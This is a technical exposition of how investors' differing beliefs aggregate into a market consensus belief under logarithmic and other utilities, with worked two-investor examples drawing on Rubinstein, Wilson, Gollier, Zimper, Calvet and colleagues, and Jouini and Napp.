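The consensus belief depends on wealth, and wealth depends on prices, so the consensus changes if A and B swap beliefs but keep their endowments. A, who owns the unit in L, now gives H a probability of 3/4, and B, who owns the unit in H, gives it 1/2. The market for L clears when 1/4 + x/2 = 1, so x, the price of a claim on H relative to a claim on L, is 1.5. The wealth shares of A and B are 2/5 and 3/5, and π(H) is 3/5. In the original economy π(H) was 2/3, because B was the one optimistic about H, and this optimism raised the price of B's own endowment, which made B richer and gave B's belief more weight.

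Although prices and beliefs depend on each other, we can find them without trial and error. Let a_i(k) be the fraction of state k's total that i owns. Claims on state k make up a fraction π(k) of the market's value, so i's share of wealth is

w_i = Σ_k π(k)a_i(k).

Together with π(s) = Σ_i w_i p_i(s), this gives a set of linear equations whose only inputs are beliefs and ownership fractions. If every investor gives every state a positive probability, the equations have exactly one solution in which the consensus probabilities sum to one. In the example, A owns everything in state L and B owns everything in state H, so w_A = π(L) and w_B = π(H). Substituting these weights gives π(H) = [1 − π(H)]/2 + 3π(H)/4, so π(H) = 2/3.

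The size of the aggregate endowment does not appear in these equations. If B has two units in H instead of one, the price of a claim on H halves relative to the price of a claim on L. B is no richer relative to A, so the consensus belief remains 2/3. An economist can therefore use the same belief to predict the effect of a better harvest in H, as long as the ownership fractions stay the same. If the extra unit went to A instead, A would own half of the endowment in H, and π(H) would fall to 4/7.

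Zimper also solves for the weights in terms of endowments and beliefs alone, using a formula for the price ratio of any two states:

q(s)/q(k) = [Σ_i e_i(k)p_i(s)] ÷ [Σ_i e_i(s)p_i(k)],

where e_i(s) is investor i's endowment in state s. For A and B this gives (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, as before. We can read it as a balance of payments. Think of each investor as selling everything and then spending the proceeds. The numerator, multiplied by q(k), is how much of the money from claims on k goes to buying claims on s. The denominator, multiplied by q(s), is how much goes the other way. With only two states, these amounts must be equal, or one of the markets would not clear.

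Zimper states the formula for any number of states, but it generally fails when there are more than two, because money can then flow in a circle. Suppose A owns one unit in L, while B owns one unit in M and another in H. Both give L a probability of 1/2. A gives M and H 1/4 each, while B gives M 1/8 and H 3/8. If a claim on L costs 1, then A and B each have wealth of 1, so spending on M is 1/4 + 1/8 and spending on H is 1/4 + 3/8. Claims on M and H therefore cost 3/8 and 5/8, but Zimper's formula gives 1/2 for both. The linear equations above give the right prices for any number of states.

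The weights do not depend on prices if each investor's fraction of the total endowment is the same in every state, because that fraction is then his or her share of wealth at any prices. With n identical endowments, every weight is 1/n and the consensus belief is a simple average. Suppose A and B had pooled their endowments before trading and each had taken half of everything. Then π(H) would be (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 5/8, and a claim on H would cost 5/3 as much as a claim on L. All of their trading would be betting, since neither would need insurance.

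Zimper uses the weights to criticize the idea that investors' mistakes average out. If the true probability of H is 5/8, A and B are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Their simple average is right, but in the original economy the market's belief is 2/3, because the richer investor overestimates H. Zimper concludes that when wealth is unequal, beliefs that are correct on average generally produce an incorrect consensus. This may not matter much in a large market, because investors' mistakes will still nearly cancel if nobody owns a large part of the wealth and the mistakes are unrelated to wealth. The problem is worse if people, like B, tend to own the assets they are too optimistic about.

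### Shifted logarithms

The result also holds for utilities of the form ln(θ_i + c), where the constant θ_i can differ between investors. Risk tolerance is θ_i + c, which rises one for one with consumption, so the slope η is 1 for everybody. Relative risk aversion is c/(θ_i + c). When θ_i is negative, −θ_i is the minimum consumption the investor must have in every state, and the investor is more cautious than a purely logarithmic one, especially when poor. When θ_i is positive, the investor is less cautious than a purely logarithmic one, and relative risk aversion rises with consumption.

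To find what these investors buy, treat θ_i + c_i(s) as the quantity that i chooses. It enters utility through a plain logarithm, and paying for it in every state costs V_i = W_i + θ_i Q, where Q is the sum of the state prices, or the price of a riskless bond that pays 1 in every state. The spending rule becomes

q(s)[θ_i + c_i(s)] = p_i(s)V_i.

An investor with a minimum level of consumption first buys enough bonds to guarantee it, then divides the remaining wealth among the states in proportion to their probabilities. An investor with a positive θ_i sells bonds and spends more than their wealth on the claims. Adding up as before shows that the market's prices are those of a single agent with utility ln(Θ + c), where Θ is the sum of the θ_i. This agent's belief is the average of the p_i, weighted by each investor's share of the sum of the V_i. The weighted average again sums to one, and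 Calvet and colleagues find that neither the aggregate endowment nor anyone's income needs adjusting.

The weights can change a lot, however, since a poor investor may have little left after paying for the minimum. Suppose A and B each need at least 0.2 units in both states. The price ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. If a claim on L costs 1, then A's wealth is 1 and B's is 2.5, and the minimum costs each of them 0.7. That leaves A with 0.3 and B with 1.8, so A's opinion has a weight of only 1/7. As a result, π(H) is 5/7 instead of 2/3, even though neither investor has changed their mind about H. A consumes 0.35 in L and 0.26 in H, which is closer to full insurance than before.

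If θ_i is positive, marginal utility at zero consumption is 1/θ_i, which is finite, so an investor may be willing to consume nothing in some state, and the spending rule may give negative consumption. For example, if θ_i is 2 for both A and B, the rule gives A a consumption of −1/8 in H. Where consumption cannot be negative, the simple average no longer gives the equilibrium.

### Rubinstein's case for the logarithmic model

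The result goes back to two papers by Mark Rubinstein. *An aggregation theorem for securities markets* (1974) looked for conditions under which investors who differ in wealth, patience, risk aversion or beliefs set prices as if they were a single investor whose characteristics are simple aggregates of theirs. Robert Wilson had studied group decisions much more generally in 1968, and Rubinstein applied his approach to a securities market. Later accounts credit the 1974 paper with the equal-wealth version of the logarithmic result, in which the consensus belief is the simple average of the investors' beliefs. Zimper credits the wealth-weighted version to Rubinstein's *The Strong Case for the Generalized Logarithmic Utility Model* (1976).

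In 1982 George Constantinides showed that, when investors share a belief, a representative agent exists under much weaker conditions than Rubinstein's. Rubinstein accepts this in the history but replies that, in the general case, it is hard to say how the agent's characteristics depend on the investors'. The special cases remain useful because they give explicit formulas.

The full title of the 1976 paper makes a broader claim, calling the generalized logarithmic model "the Premier Model of Financial Markets". "Generalized" refers to the shifted logarithm, which Rubinstein applies to consumption at many dates. The model has explicit solutions for prices and for what investors buy, even when investors differ in wealth, lifespan, patience, attitude to risk and beliefs. In the model, people also have a reason to want riskless bonds of different maturities. An investor who needs a minimum level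 of consumption at every date can secure it with an annuity, a bundle of bonds that pays the same amount at each date.

The main rival was the capital asset pricing model, which relates an asset's expected return to how closely its returns move with the market's. Economists often justify that model by assuming that returns are jointly normally distributed. Rubinstein points out in his history that this assumption conflicts with limited liability, because it allows the value of the whole market to become negative. The logarithmic model needs no assumption about how returns are distributed, and Alan Kraus and Robert Litzenberger had already argued in 1975 that it accommodates differing beliefs more easily. In a review of Rubinstein's *A History of the Theory of Investments*, French (2006) describes the choice as one between restricting tastes and restricting beliefs. French also quotes Rubinstein's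 explanation for the success of the rival models, that economists had "inherited habits of thought".

Rubinstein reports a better reason for doubt in the history. In 1975, Marshall Blume and Irwin Friend used data on household wealth to estimate that the typical investor has relative risk aversion of about 2, while a purely logarithmic investor has relative risk aversion of 1. A minimum level of consumption can raise the logarithmic investor's figure, which is also 2 when θ_i = −1 and consumption is 2. But that figure falls as consumption rises, whereas Blume and Friend found relative risk aversion to be roughly constant.

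### "Composite" and "consensus" beliefs

Later authors disagree about the meaning of "composite beliefs", one of two terms Rubinstein used for the beliefs of a representative agent. Norman says that in the 1974 paper they are an unweighted arithmetic average of individual beliefs. Zimper quotes a passage from the same paper in which they are a geometric average, along with Rubinstein's warning that such an average "does not fulfill all the properties of a probability measure". If A and B had equal and constant absolute risk aversion, the geometric averages of their probabilities would be 0.354 for L and 0.612 for H, which add up to 0.966 rather than 1.

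Rubinstein's explanation in the history allows for both versions. A composite characteristic depends only on the given features of the economy, while a consensus characteristic may also depend on prices. The arithmetic average is the composite belief of logarithmic investors with equal wealth, and the geometric average is the composite belief of investors with constant absolute risk aversion. Norman's description therefore covers only the first case.

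The distinction is less clear than it looks, because solving for an equilibrium expresses everything in terms of the given features of the economy, as the linear equations do for π. *Necessary Conditions for Aggregation in Securities Markets* provides a firmer test by requiring that it should not matter who initially owns which securities. The logarithmic belief fails this test, because π(H) would be 3/5 instead of 2/3 if A owned the unit in H and B owned the unit in L.

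## Which utilities let belief be separated from risk attitude

In one family of utilities, risk tolerance is linear in consumption, with the same slope η for all investors. These utilities let the planner's objective split into a weight for each state and one utility function for total consumption. But the weights sum to one for any set of beliefs only if η is 1, which is the case of logarithmic utility.

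### Adding up risk tolerance

Belief separates from risk attitude if the planner's maximized sum in each state can be written as

U_s(e) = m(s)U(e) + K(s),

with the same function U in every state. As in the logarithmic case, K(s) has no effect on prices. The weight m(s) is the consensus characteristic. It takes the place of a probability in the pricing equation, q(s) = m(s)U′(e(s)), but nothing so far makes the weights sum to one.

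To see when this split is possible, suppose the total in state s rises by just enough to lower U_s′ by one per cent. The planner keeps p_i(s)u_i′(c_i)/λ_i equal to U_s′ for every investor, so each investor's marginal utility must also fall by one per cent, which takes T_i(c_i)/100 more units of consumption. The group's risk tolerance, T_s(e) = −U_s′(e)/U_s″(e), is therefore the sum of its members' tolerances:

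T_s(e) = Σ_i T_i(c_i).

Each investor gets the fraction T_i(c_i)/T_s(e) of any small increase in the total.

If belief separates, m(s) cancels from the group's risk tolerance, T_s(e) = −U_s′(e)/U_s″(e), so risk tolerance at any given total e is the same in every state. Conversely, if risk tolerance is the same in L and H at every total, then U_L′ and U_H′ fall at the same proportional rate, 1/T_s(e), as the total rises. Their ratio U_H′(e)/U_L′(e) is therefore constant and equals m(H)/m(L).

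Disagreement makes this condition hard to satisfy because it changes how the planner splits a given total. In the earlier example, where A had logarithmic utility and B had γ = 2, the planner split 6 units into 4 for A and 2 for B in L, but gave each 3 in H. A's tolerance equals A's consumption, and B's is half of B's consumption, so the group's tolerance is 5 in L and 4.5 in H. No single utility function can have both values at a total of 6.

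Moving a little consumption from investor A to investor B changes the sum of their risk tolerances in proportion to the difference between the slopes of those tolerances. For the sum to stay the same under any beliefs, the slopes must be equal at every pair of consumption levels. Since we can vary A's consumption while holding B's fixed, each slope must also be constant. Each investor's tolerance is therefore T_i(c) = θ_i + ηc, where θ_i can differ between investors but η is the same for all of them. The group's tolerance is then Σθ_i + ηe, however the planner splits total consumption e.

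### Wilson's theorem and its correction

The condition comes from Wilson (1968), *The theory of syndicates*. A syndicate is a group of people who make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. Wilson showed that a group whose members disagree acts like one expected-utility maximizer, with a group utility and a group probability, if and only if each member's share in each state is a linear function of the total. Within a state, each member then receives a constant fraction of every extra unit, though the fraction can differ between states. A common slope η produces sharing rules of this kind.

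The "only if" part is wrong. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) proved in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. An earlier draft, *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (1981), contains a counterexample with two investors who have logarithmic utility and disagree, and a third who has square-root utility and holds the consensus belief of the first two.

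We can build the same counterexample from A and B by making both logarithmic and adding an investor C who has γ = 1/2, owns one unit in each state and gives H a probability of 2/3. A claim on H costs twice as much as a claim on L, which matches C's odds, so C does not trade and the other two trade as before. A and B together act like one logarithmic investor who also gives H a probability of 2/3, so a single agent with that belief can represent all three. But the sharing rule is not linear, because A and B together receive 1 unit when the total is 2 and only 2 units when the total is 6.

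This works only because C's belief matches the consensus of the other two. B and C could not form such a group alone, because they disagree and their tolerances have different slopes. The 1983 paper shows that linear sharing is necessary when the group is "arbitrarily decomposable", meaning that its members could form it by merging subgroups in any order, with each subgroup acting as one person. Linear sharing is therefore also necessary for the group to have a representative agent whatever its members believe.

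Amershi and Stoeckenius illustrate the practical difference with an example. A and B could invite C to join by publishing a prospectus with their joint belief and joint utility. If B and C wanted to recruit A, they would have to disclose more than that, even though all three could act as one person once A had joined. An economist who wants a formula that works with any beliefs can't rely on exceptions like this and needs the common slope.

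### Formulas for the consensus characteristic

When every investor has the same constant relative risk aversion γ, the planner's first-order condition gives

c_i = [p_i(s)/λ_i]^(1/γ) × U_s′(e)^(−1/γ).

Adding this up over investors and solving for U_s′(e) gives a function of the state multiplied by e^(−γ). The function of the state is

m(s) = [Σ_i a_i p_i(s)^(1/γ)]^γ,

where a_i is proportional to λ_i^(−1/γ) and the a_i sum to one. This choice of scale ensures that m(s) equals p(s) when everyone holds the same belief p. Zimper takes this form from a 2007 paper by Jouini and Napp, who introduced the name "consensus characteristic". Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, derives an equivalent formula for the whole family with linear tolerance, in which η takes the place of 1/γ and the constants θ_i do not appear.

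m(s) is a weighted power mean. With γ = 1/2 it is the square root of the average squared probability, and with γ = 2 it is the square of the average square root. With γ = 1 it is the ordinary average from the logarithmic case, where the a_i are the investors' shares of wealth. As γ approaches zero, the planner gives everything in a state to whoever has the highest p_i(s)/λ_i, and Gollier notes that the weight on the state becomes proportional to that value.

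Substituting m(s) back into the first-order condition gives each investor's consumption:

c_i(s) = a_i e(s) × [p_i(s)/m(s)]^(1/γ).

Investors therefore make smaller bets when risk aversion γ is higher. An investor whose probability for a state is 21 per cent above m(s) consumes 10 per cent more than a_i e(s) if γ = 2, and 46 per cent more if γ = 1/2.

For A and B, with their original beliefs and endowments, the results are:

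| γ | m(L) | m(H) | Sum of m | π(H) after normalizing | A's consumption in L | A's consumption in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.351 | 0.679 | 1.030 | 0.659 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.323 | 0.662 | 0.985 | 0.672 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Dividing each m(s) by the sum normalizes the values and leaves the price ratio unchanged. The consensus probability of H barely changes as γ quadruples from the first row to the last. The amount of betting changes much more. A consumes nearly four times as much in L as in H when γ = 1/2, but less than one and a half times as much when γ = 2.

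Constant absolute risk aversion is the case η = 0. Each investor's tolerance T_i is then a fixed number. Taking logarithms of the first-order condition, multiplying by T_i and adding up gives

m(s) = Π_i p_i(s)^(τ_i), where τ_i = T_i/Σ_j T_j.

This is the geometric mean in Pennock and Wellman's formula before normalization, and it applies to any number of states. Wealth does not appear because the planner's weights 1/λ_i affect only the scale of U. Investors can differ in how cautious they are, because any constant tolerance has a slope of zero. Zimper points out that Rubinstein's 1974 paper already allowed for such differences.

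If A and B are equally tolerant, normalizing the geometric mean gives π(H) = 0.634. This rises to 0.675 if B is twice as tolerant as A and falls to 0.591 if A is twice as tolerant as B. The power mean also approaches a geometric mean as γ grows without limit, but one weighted by shares of wealth. Because B is richer than A, π(H) then approaches 0.678, and the sum of m approaches 0.971.

### Why the weights sum to one only for logarithmic utility

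Suppose γ is below 1. The function x^(1/γ) is then convex, so the average of p_i(s)^(1/γ) is at least as large as the average of p_i(s) raised to the power 1/γ, using the weights a_i for both averages. It is strictly larger if investors disagree about state s. Raising both sides to the power γ gives

m(s) ≥ Σ_i a_i p_i(s).

When we sum this over all states, the right side equals one, because each investor's probabilities sum to one and so do the a_i. The sum of m is therefore greater than one if investors disagree about any state.

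If γ is above 1, x^(1/γ) is concave, the inequality reverses, and the sum of m is less than one. If γ = 1, the two sides are equal. The sum is also below one under constant absolute risk aversion when investors disagree, because a weighted geometric mean is smaller than the arithmetic mean with the same weights unless all the numbers are equal.

For small disagreements, a second-order approximation gives the size of the gap:

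Σ_s m(s) − 1 ≈ ½(1/γ − 1) × Σ_s [variance of p_i(s)]/[mean of p_i(s)],

where the mean and variance across investors use the weights a_i. Doubling every difference of opinion roughly quadruples the gap. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3 for A and B, the approximation gives 0.031 for γ = 1/2 and −0.016 for γ = 2, close to the exact values of 0.030 and −0.015. This gap is the aggregation bias, and something else in the economy has to absorb it: Calvet and colleagues, for example, adjust the size of the aggregate endowment.

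### Disagreement about a single state

The same inequality determines how disagreement affects the price of a claim. In Rubinstein's example, the price stayed the same when the opinions of two equally wealthy logarithmic investors moved apart from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.7. Suppose instead that these pairs of opinions apply to two different states with the same total, and that the investors have equal weights a_i. A claim on the state with the wider disagreement then costs 16 per cent less than a claim on the other if γ = 2, and 21 per cent more if γ = 1/2.

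Gollier attributes this to two opposing effects. When disagreement is wide, the optimist consumes most of what is available in the state. The planner puts more weight on the optimist's consumption there, so this allocation makes the group effectively richer and lowers the value of an extra unit of consumption. But unequal consumption also has a precautionary effect, which raises that value by an amount that depends on prudence, −u‴/u″. Disagreement raises the price if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion, or equivalently if η exceeds 1. With constant relative risk aversion, this means γ below 1. Gollier credits the result for states with equal average probabilities to Varian (1985) and Ingersoll (1987), and extends it to states where the averages differ.

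One consequence is that the consensus can contradict a belief that everybody shares. Suppose that two investors with equal weights a_i give the states L, M and H these probabilities:

| | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second investor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Both investors think M has a probability of 0.2. After normalizing, the consensus probability of M is 0.167 if γ = 1/2, 0.2 if γ = 1, and 0.231 if γ = 2. With γ = 2, disagreement reduces m in the other two states, so dividing by the sum of m across all three states raises the probability of M.

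The consensus odds between any two states still lie between the lowest and highest individual odds, because the ratio m(H)/m(L) is a power mean of the investors' ratios. With only two states, the odds determine the probability, so the consensus of A and B lies within the range of their beliefs.

In a two-state economy, disagreement moves the consensus in a predictable direction. If A and B have equal weights, π(H) is 0.625 for γ = 1, 0.629 for γ = 2 and 0.617 for γ = 1/2. Their probabilities differ by 1/4 in both states, but the disagreement is proportionally larger for L, the less likely state. When γ exceeds 1, disagreement therefore reduces m(L) by a larger proportion than m(H), which moves the consensus towards the likelier state. Gollier proves the general result for two states that if η is below 1, the planner should be more certain than the average member of the group, provided the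 spread of weighted opinions around the average is symmetric and the same in both states.

### How much each investor's belief counts

The formulas for m(s) require a common slope, but Gollier also gives a local rule that holds for any smooth, risk-averse utilities. Take two states with the same total, and suppose that investor i thinks the second state slightly more likely than the first, by a proportion d ln p_i. Keeping the first-order condition satisfied requires i's consumption to change by

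dc_i = T_i(c_i) × (d ln p_i − d ln U_s′).

These changes must add up to zero because the total is the same. Solving for the change in the planner's marginal utility gives

d ln U_s′ = Σ_i R_i d ln p_i, where R_i = T_i(c_i)/Σ_j T_j(c_j).

Each investor's belief counts in proportion to their risk tolerance. If one investor has a third of the group's total risk tolerance and thinks the second state is one per cent more likely than the first, while everyone else thinks the two are equally likely, a claim on the second state costs a third of one per cent more.

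R_i is also the fraction of any small increase in the total that goes to investor i, so the group's belief depends on the beliefs of the investors who bear its risk. An investor with no tolerance for risk consumes the same amount whatever happens and has no influence. If one investor is risk-neutral and the rest are not, that investor takes on all the risk at the margin, and the group's belief is the same as theirs as long as they have consumption left to give up.

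Gollier applies the rule to a couple, Mr and Mrs Jones, who have to decide how much to insure against floods and earthquakes. Suppose that they have the same utility function and equal weights a_i, and that these are their probabilities:

| | Flood | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Jones | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mr Jones | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Geometric mean | 0.141 | 0.141 |
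| m with γ = 2 | 0.146 | 0.183 |

The couple would treat the two disasters as equally likely if they used the geometric mean, and the earthquake as 50 per cent more likely if they used the arithmetic mean. The correct figure when γ = 2 is 26 per cent. Mrs Jones consumes more than her husband in both disasters because she thinks they are more likely than he does. Her risk tolerance is therefore higher in those cases, which gives her opinion more weight. Under constant absolute risk aversion, risk tolerance does not depend on consumption, so her higher consumption would not give her opinion more weight.

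The general result applies when investors have identical utilities and what Gollier calls disagreement increases from one state to another, meaning that the investors with the larger weighted probabilities, p_i(s)/λ_i, in the first state also have the larger proportional increases in probability. The geometric mean then understates the rise in the collective probability if tolerance increases with consumption, and the arithmetic mean overstates it if the slope of tolerance is below 1. Gollier reports that most specialists believe the slope is below 1, because asset prices seem to imply a relative risk aversion well above 1. If they are right, a planner who averages opinions arithmetically will buy too many claims on states where people disagree strongly.

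### When risk aversion differs between investors

If the slopes of investors' risk tolerance differ, R_i changes with the total, so no fixed consensus belief exists. Gollier shows that an investor's influence grows with the total if the slope of their risk tolerance exceeds the group's tolerance-weighted average slope. When every investor has constant relative risk aversion γ, which may differ between investors, the slope is 1/γ, so influence shifts towards the less risk-averse as the total grows.

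Gollier illustrates this with a logarithmic investor and an investor who has γ = 2, in a state where p_i(s)/λ_i is the same for both. They then split any total as the same pair did earlier, when they shared a belief:

| Total to divide | Logarithmic investor's consumption | Other investor's consumption | Logarithmic investor's influence, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
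| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4/5 |

This explains why, when A was logarithmic and B had γ = 2, the planner's odds on H moved away from B's 3 to 1 and towards A's even odds as the total grew. A considers L and H equally likely, while B considers H three times as likely as L. The effect of B's view on the planner's marginal utility depends on B's influence, which averages about 0.42 when there are 2 units to divide and 0.26 when there are 6.

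The two ways separation fails are mathematically the same. If the group's risk tolerance depends on beliefs, then the influence of beliefs depends on aggregate wealth, because both describe how beliefs and aggregate wealth jointly affect ln U_s′(e). An economist can therefore describe the representative agent as having either a fixed utility function and a belief that changes with aggregate wealth, or a fixed belief and a utility function that changes with the state.

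*Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents* (Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues, 2011) follows these shifts over time in an economy whose aggregate endowment grows randomly. Every investor has constant relative risk aversion and a fixed opinion about the growth rate, but the group's risk aversion and optimism fluctuate because they are averages weighted by risk tolerance. If investors differ only in risk aversion, the most risk-averse dominate when the endowment is very low, so the group becomes more risk-averse in a recession.

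If investors differ only in their beliefs, pessimists dominate in bad times because they bet on them. This shift is compatible with a fixed consensus belief because, with a common γ, the pessimists' influence in a state depends on the probabilities that investors assigned to it, not on the total the planner has to divide there.

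## Aggregation bias and three ways to absorb it

The consensus characteristic m gives the right relative price for every claim, but for A and B it sums to 1.030 if γ = 1/2 and to 0.985 if γ = 2. A belief must sum to 1, so the surplus or shortfall has to be absorbed elsewhere. Calvet and colleagues adjust the size of the aggregate endowment. *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Jouini and Napp, 2007) keeps the endowment and adjusts a discount factor instead, so the representative agent cares more or less about the future than the investors do. Zimper divides m by its sum and argues that this is enough, which is correct when people consume at only one date, but not otherwise.

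### Finding the adjustment coefficient

In Calvet and colleagues' imagined economy, everyone shares a belief π and the aggregate endowment is r times its actual size in every state, while prices and each λ_i keep their original values. Negishi's planner then has a marginal utility of U′(re(s)) in state s, and the first-order condition gives

π(s) = q(s)/U′(re(s)).

When r is close to zero, marginal utility is very large and the sum of these numbers is very small. As r rises, marginal utility falls towards zero and the sum grows without limit. The sum therefore equals one at exactly one value of r, the adjustment coefficient r°.

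This short argument proves both existence and uniqueness. It assumes that marginal utility falls from infinity to zero as consumption rises, but investors can have different utility functions. Calvet and colleagues also give a longer proof of existence, which uses probabilities the way ordinary equilibrium proofs use prices. If investors want more consumption in some state than the imagined endowment provides, lowering the probability of that state reduces their demand.

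The method works even when belief does not separate from risk attitude. Take the earlier case in which A is logarithmic, B has γ = 2, λ_A = 1/2 and λ_B = 1/4, with 6 units in each state. The state prices are then 1/4 for L and 1/3 for H. Because the total is the same in both states, U′ is too, and the probabilities sum to one only if U′ = 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12, so π(H) is 4/7. At this marginal utility, A consumes 3.43 units and B consumes 2.62, or 6.05 in total, so r° is 1.008. As before, a different total would give a different belief.

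If everybody has the same constant relative risk aversion, multiplying the endowment by r multiplies U′ by r^(−γ) in every state. The equation then has an explicit solution:

r° = [Σ_s m(s)]^(−1/γ).

For A and B with their original beliefs and endowments, r° is 0.942 if γ = 1/2, so an economist would have to imagine an endowment 5.8 per cent smaller than the real one. If γ = 2, r° is 1.008 and the imagined endowment is 0.8 per cent larger than the real one.

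### Why the endowment grows or shrinks

Calvet and colleagues prove that when investors disagree and their risk tolerance is linear with a common slope η, r° exceeds 1 exactly when η is below 1. At r = 1, the formula for π(s) gives m(s). When η is below 1, m sums to less than one, so r has to rise above 1 to bring the total up to one. The result covers constant absolute risk aversion.

The economic reason is that investors respond asymmetrically to optimism and pessimism. If risk tolerance rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of consumption, an investor's holdings of a claim are a concave function of the probability the investor assigns to the state. Pessimists then cut their holdings by more than equally strong optimists raise theirs. With γ = 2, A consumes 0.333 and B consumes 0.674 in both states of the imagined economy. In state L of the real economy, A consumes 0.078 more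 than this and B consumes 0.086 less, so the imagined endowment exceeds the real one by 0.008.

To keep λ_A and λ_B unchanged, the extra endowment must raise A's wealth by 1.6 per cent and B's by 0.4 per cent. A needs more compensation for adopting the consensus belief because A's own belief is further from it than B's.

For small disagreements and constant relative risk aversion, r° − 1 is roughly

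½η(1 − η) × Σ_s [variance of p_i(s)]/[mean of p_i(s)],

with the mean and variance weighted as before. Among cautious investors the adjustment is therefore largest when γ is about 2. It disappears as γ approaches 1, and also as γ becomes very large, because extremely cautious investors hardly bet on their opinions.

Outside the family with a common slope, the direction of the adjustment is harder to predict. Suppose A has logarithmic utility and B has γ = 2, so neither slope is above 1. The total is 2 units in L and 6 in H, and both investors have λ = 1. If A gives H a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4, r° is 0.984. If they swap beliefs, it is 1.026. A's influence grows with the total, so r° depends on which investor is more optimistic about H. Calvet and colleagues' formula for r° has a separate term for this association between beliefs and risk tolerance. The term is zero when there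 is no aggregate risk, or when risk tolerance is linear with a common slope.

### Dividing by the sum

Zimper's repair is the simplest of the three:

π(s) = m(s)/Σ_k m(k).

Calvet and colleagues obtain the same belief when relative risk aversion is constant and there is only one date, because r° multiplies every m(s) by the same number. Raising the representative agent's marginal utility by 1.5 per cent in every state does not affect any choice between L and H. Zimper concludes that logarithmic utility is special only in that m needs no normalizing.

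The larger endowment keeps consumption the same for an investor whose belief does not change. Suppose a third investor, too small to affect the market, already holds the consensus belief when γ = 2. Moving to the imagined economy leaves this investor's belief unchanged, so it should not change the investor's consumption. If the endowment keeps its actual size and every λ_i changes by the same factor, the investor consumes 0.8 per cent less in both states. Rescaling the endowment by r° removes this discrepancy. The representative agent's belief and the market's prices are the same with or without this rescaling.

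Calvet and colleagues point out that one can also leave the endowment alone and change the representative agent's utility from U(e) to U(r°e)/r°. The new function has the same risk aversion as the old one only when relative risk aversion is constant. Otherwise, adjusting the endowment and changing the utility can give different beliefs.

Take A and B with their usual beliefs, and let both have constant absolute risk aversion of 1. The total endowment is 1 in L and 2 in H, so the average is 0.5 in L and 1 in H. As before, normalizing the geometric means of their probabilities, 0.354 and 0.612, gives π(H) = 0.634. Rescaling requires

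0.354e^(0.5(r° − 1)) + 0.612e^(r° − 1) = 1,

so r° is 1.042 and π(H), which is the second term, is 0.639. These are not the only possibilities:

| Representative agent | Endowment in L | Endowment in H | Absolute risk aversion | π(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized belief | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Rescaled endowment | 0.521 | 1.042 | 1 | 0.639 |
| Rescaled utility | 0.5 | 1 | 1.042 | 0.639 |
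| Normalized belief, with the total endowment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.741 |

All four agents are content to hold their endowments when a claim on H costs 1.05 times as much as a claim on L. The second and third are two descriptions of the same agent. The last row comes from Zimper's other version of the model, in which the agent has an individual investor's utility but owns everything. That agent faces a much larger difference in consumption between L and H, so explaining the same prices requires a much higher probability of H.

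Zimper objects that r° usually has no explicit formula. This is a minor inconvenience, since r° solves a single equation whose left side always rises with r. More interestingly, he shows that under constant absolute risk aversion, the normalized belief results from using a different adjustment coefficient in each state. In the example, the coefficients are 1.069 for L and 1.035 for H, so the imagined average endowments are 0.535 and 1.035. Normalizing therefore adds 0.035 units of consumption in both states, whereas Calvet and colleagues add 4.2 per cent to both.

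Adding a fixed amount also preserves prices and every investor's valuations. If investors already share a belief, the amount is zero, so this method also returns the shared belief. Calvet and colleagues get a unique answer because they fix the proportions of the imagined endowment in advance. Either method would meet their three aims if those proportions could depend on investors' beliefs, and neither 0.634 nor 0.639 is clearly the market's real opinion. When the endowment is the same in both states, adding a fixed amount is equivalent to adding a fixed percentage, so both methods give the same belief.

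### When people consume at several dates

Normalizing works in a one-date economy because only relative prices matter there. If people consume both today and later, the sum of m affects the price of future consumption in terms of present consumption, which determines the interest rate.

Suppose L or H occurs at each of two future dates. A and B hold their usual beliefs about each date and treat the two dates as independent. Both have γ = 2, and neither is impatient. The total endowment is always 1, and A and B have weights a_i of 1/3 and 2/3. The planner's formula for m now applies to each history, meaning the sequence of states so far:

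| History so far | m | Sum of m over the two continuations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (today) | 1 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| L | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.983 |
| H | 0.661 | 0.652 | 0.986 |

A bond that pays one unit at the first future date costs 0.985 units of consumption today. A patient agent who owns the whole endowment consumes 1 unit at every date, so marginal utility never changes, and the agent would pay exactly 1 for the bond whatever it believes about L and H. No choice of probabilities gives a price of 0.985, so no way of normalizing m can be enough.

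Normalizing separately at each date does not help either, because the probability of L at the first future date then depends on which date's sum we divide by. Dividing by the sum at the first future date gives 0.3288. Dividing by the sum at the second, and adding up the histories that begin with L, gives 0.3282.

Jouini and Napp describe the problem as the failure of the consensus characteristic m to be a martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected value at the next date, given current information, equals its value now. The ratio of an investor's probability of each history to its probability under any chosen reference belief must be a martingale under that reference belief, because the probability of a history equals the combined probability of its continuations. In all three rows of the table, m is not a martingale, but with logarithmic utility it is one in every row, since an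 average of the investors' probabilities also has this property. Zimper quotes the 2007 article as concluding that, in other cases, m "cannot be interpreted as a proper belief".

Zimper replies that the normalized characteristic can be a martingale for any γ. He applies the normalization to complete histories and derives earlier probabilities from these by Bayes's rule, so the martingale property holds automatically. He wants a true probability so that it makes sense to ask whether the agent is Bayesian. In a companion paper, he shows that prices rule out riskless profits if and only if the representative agent updates by Bayes's rule.

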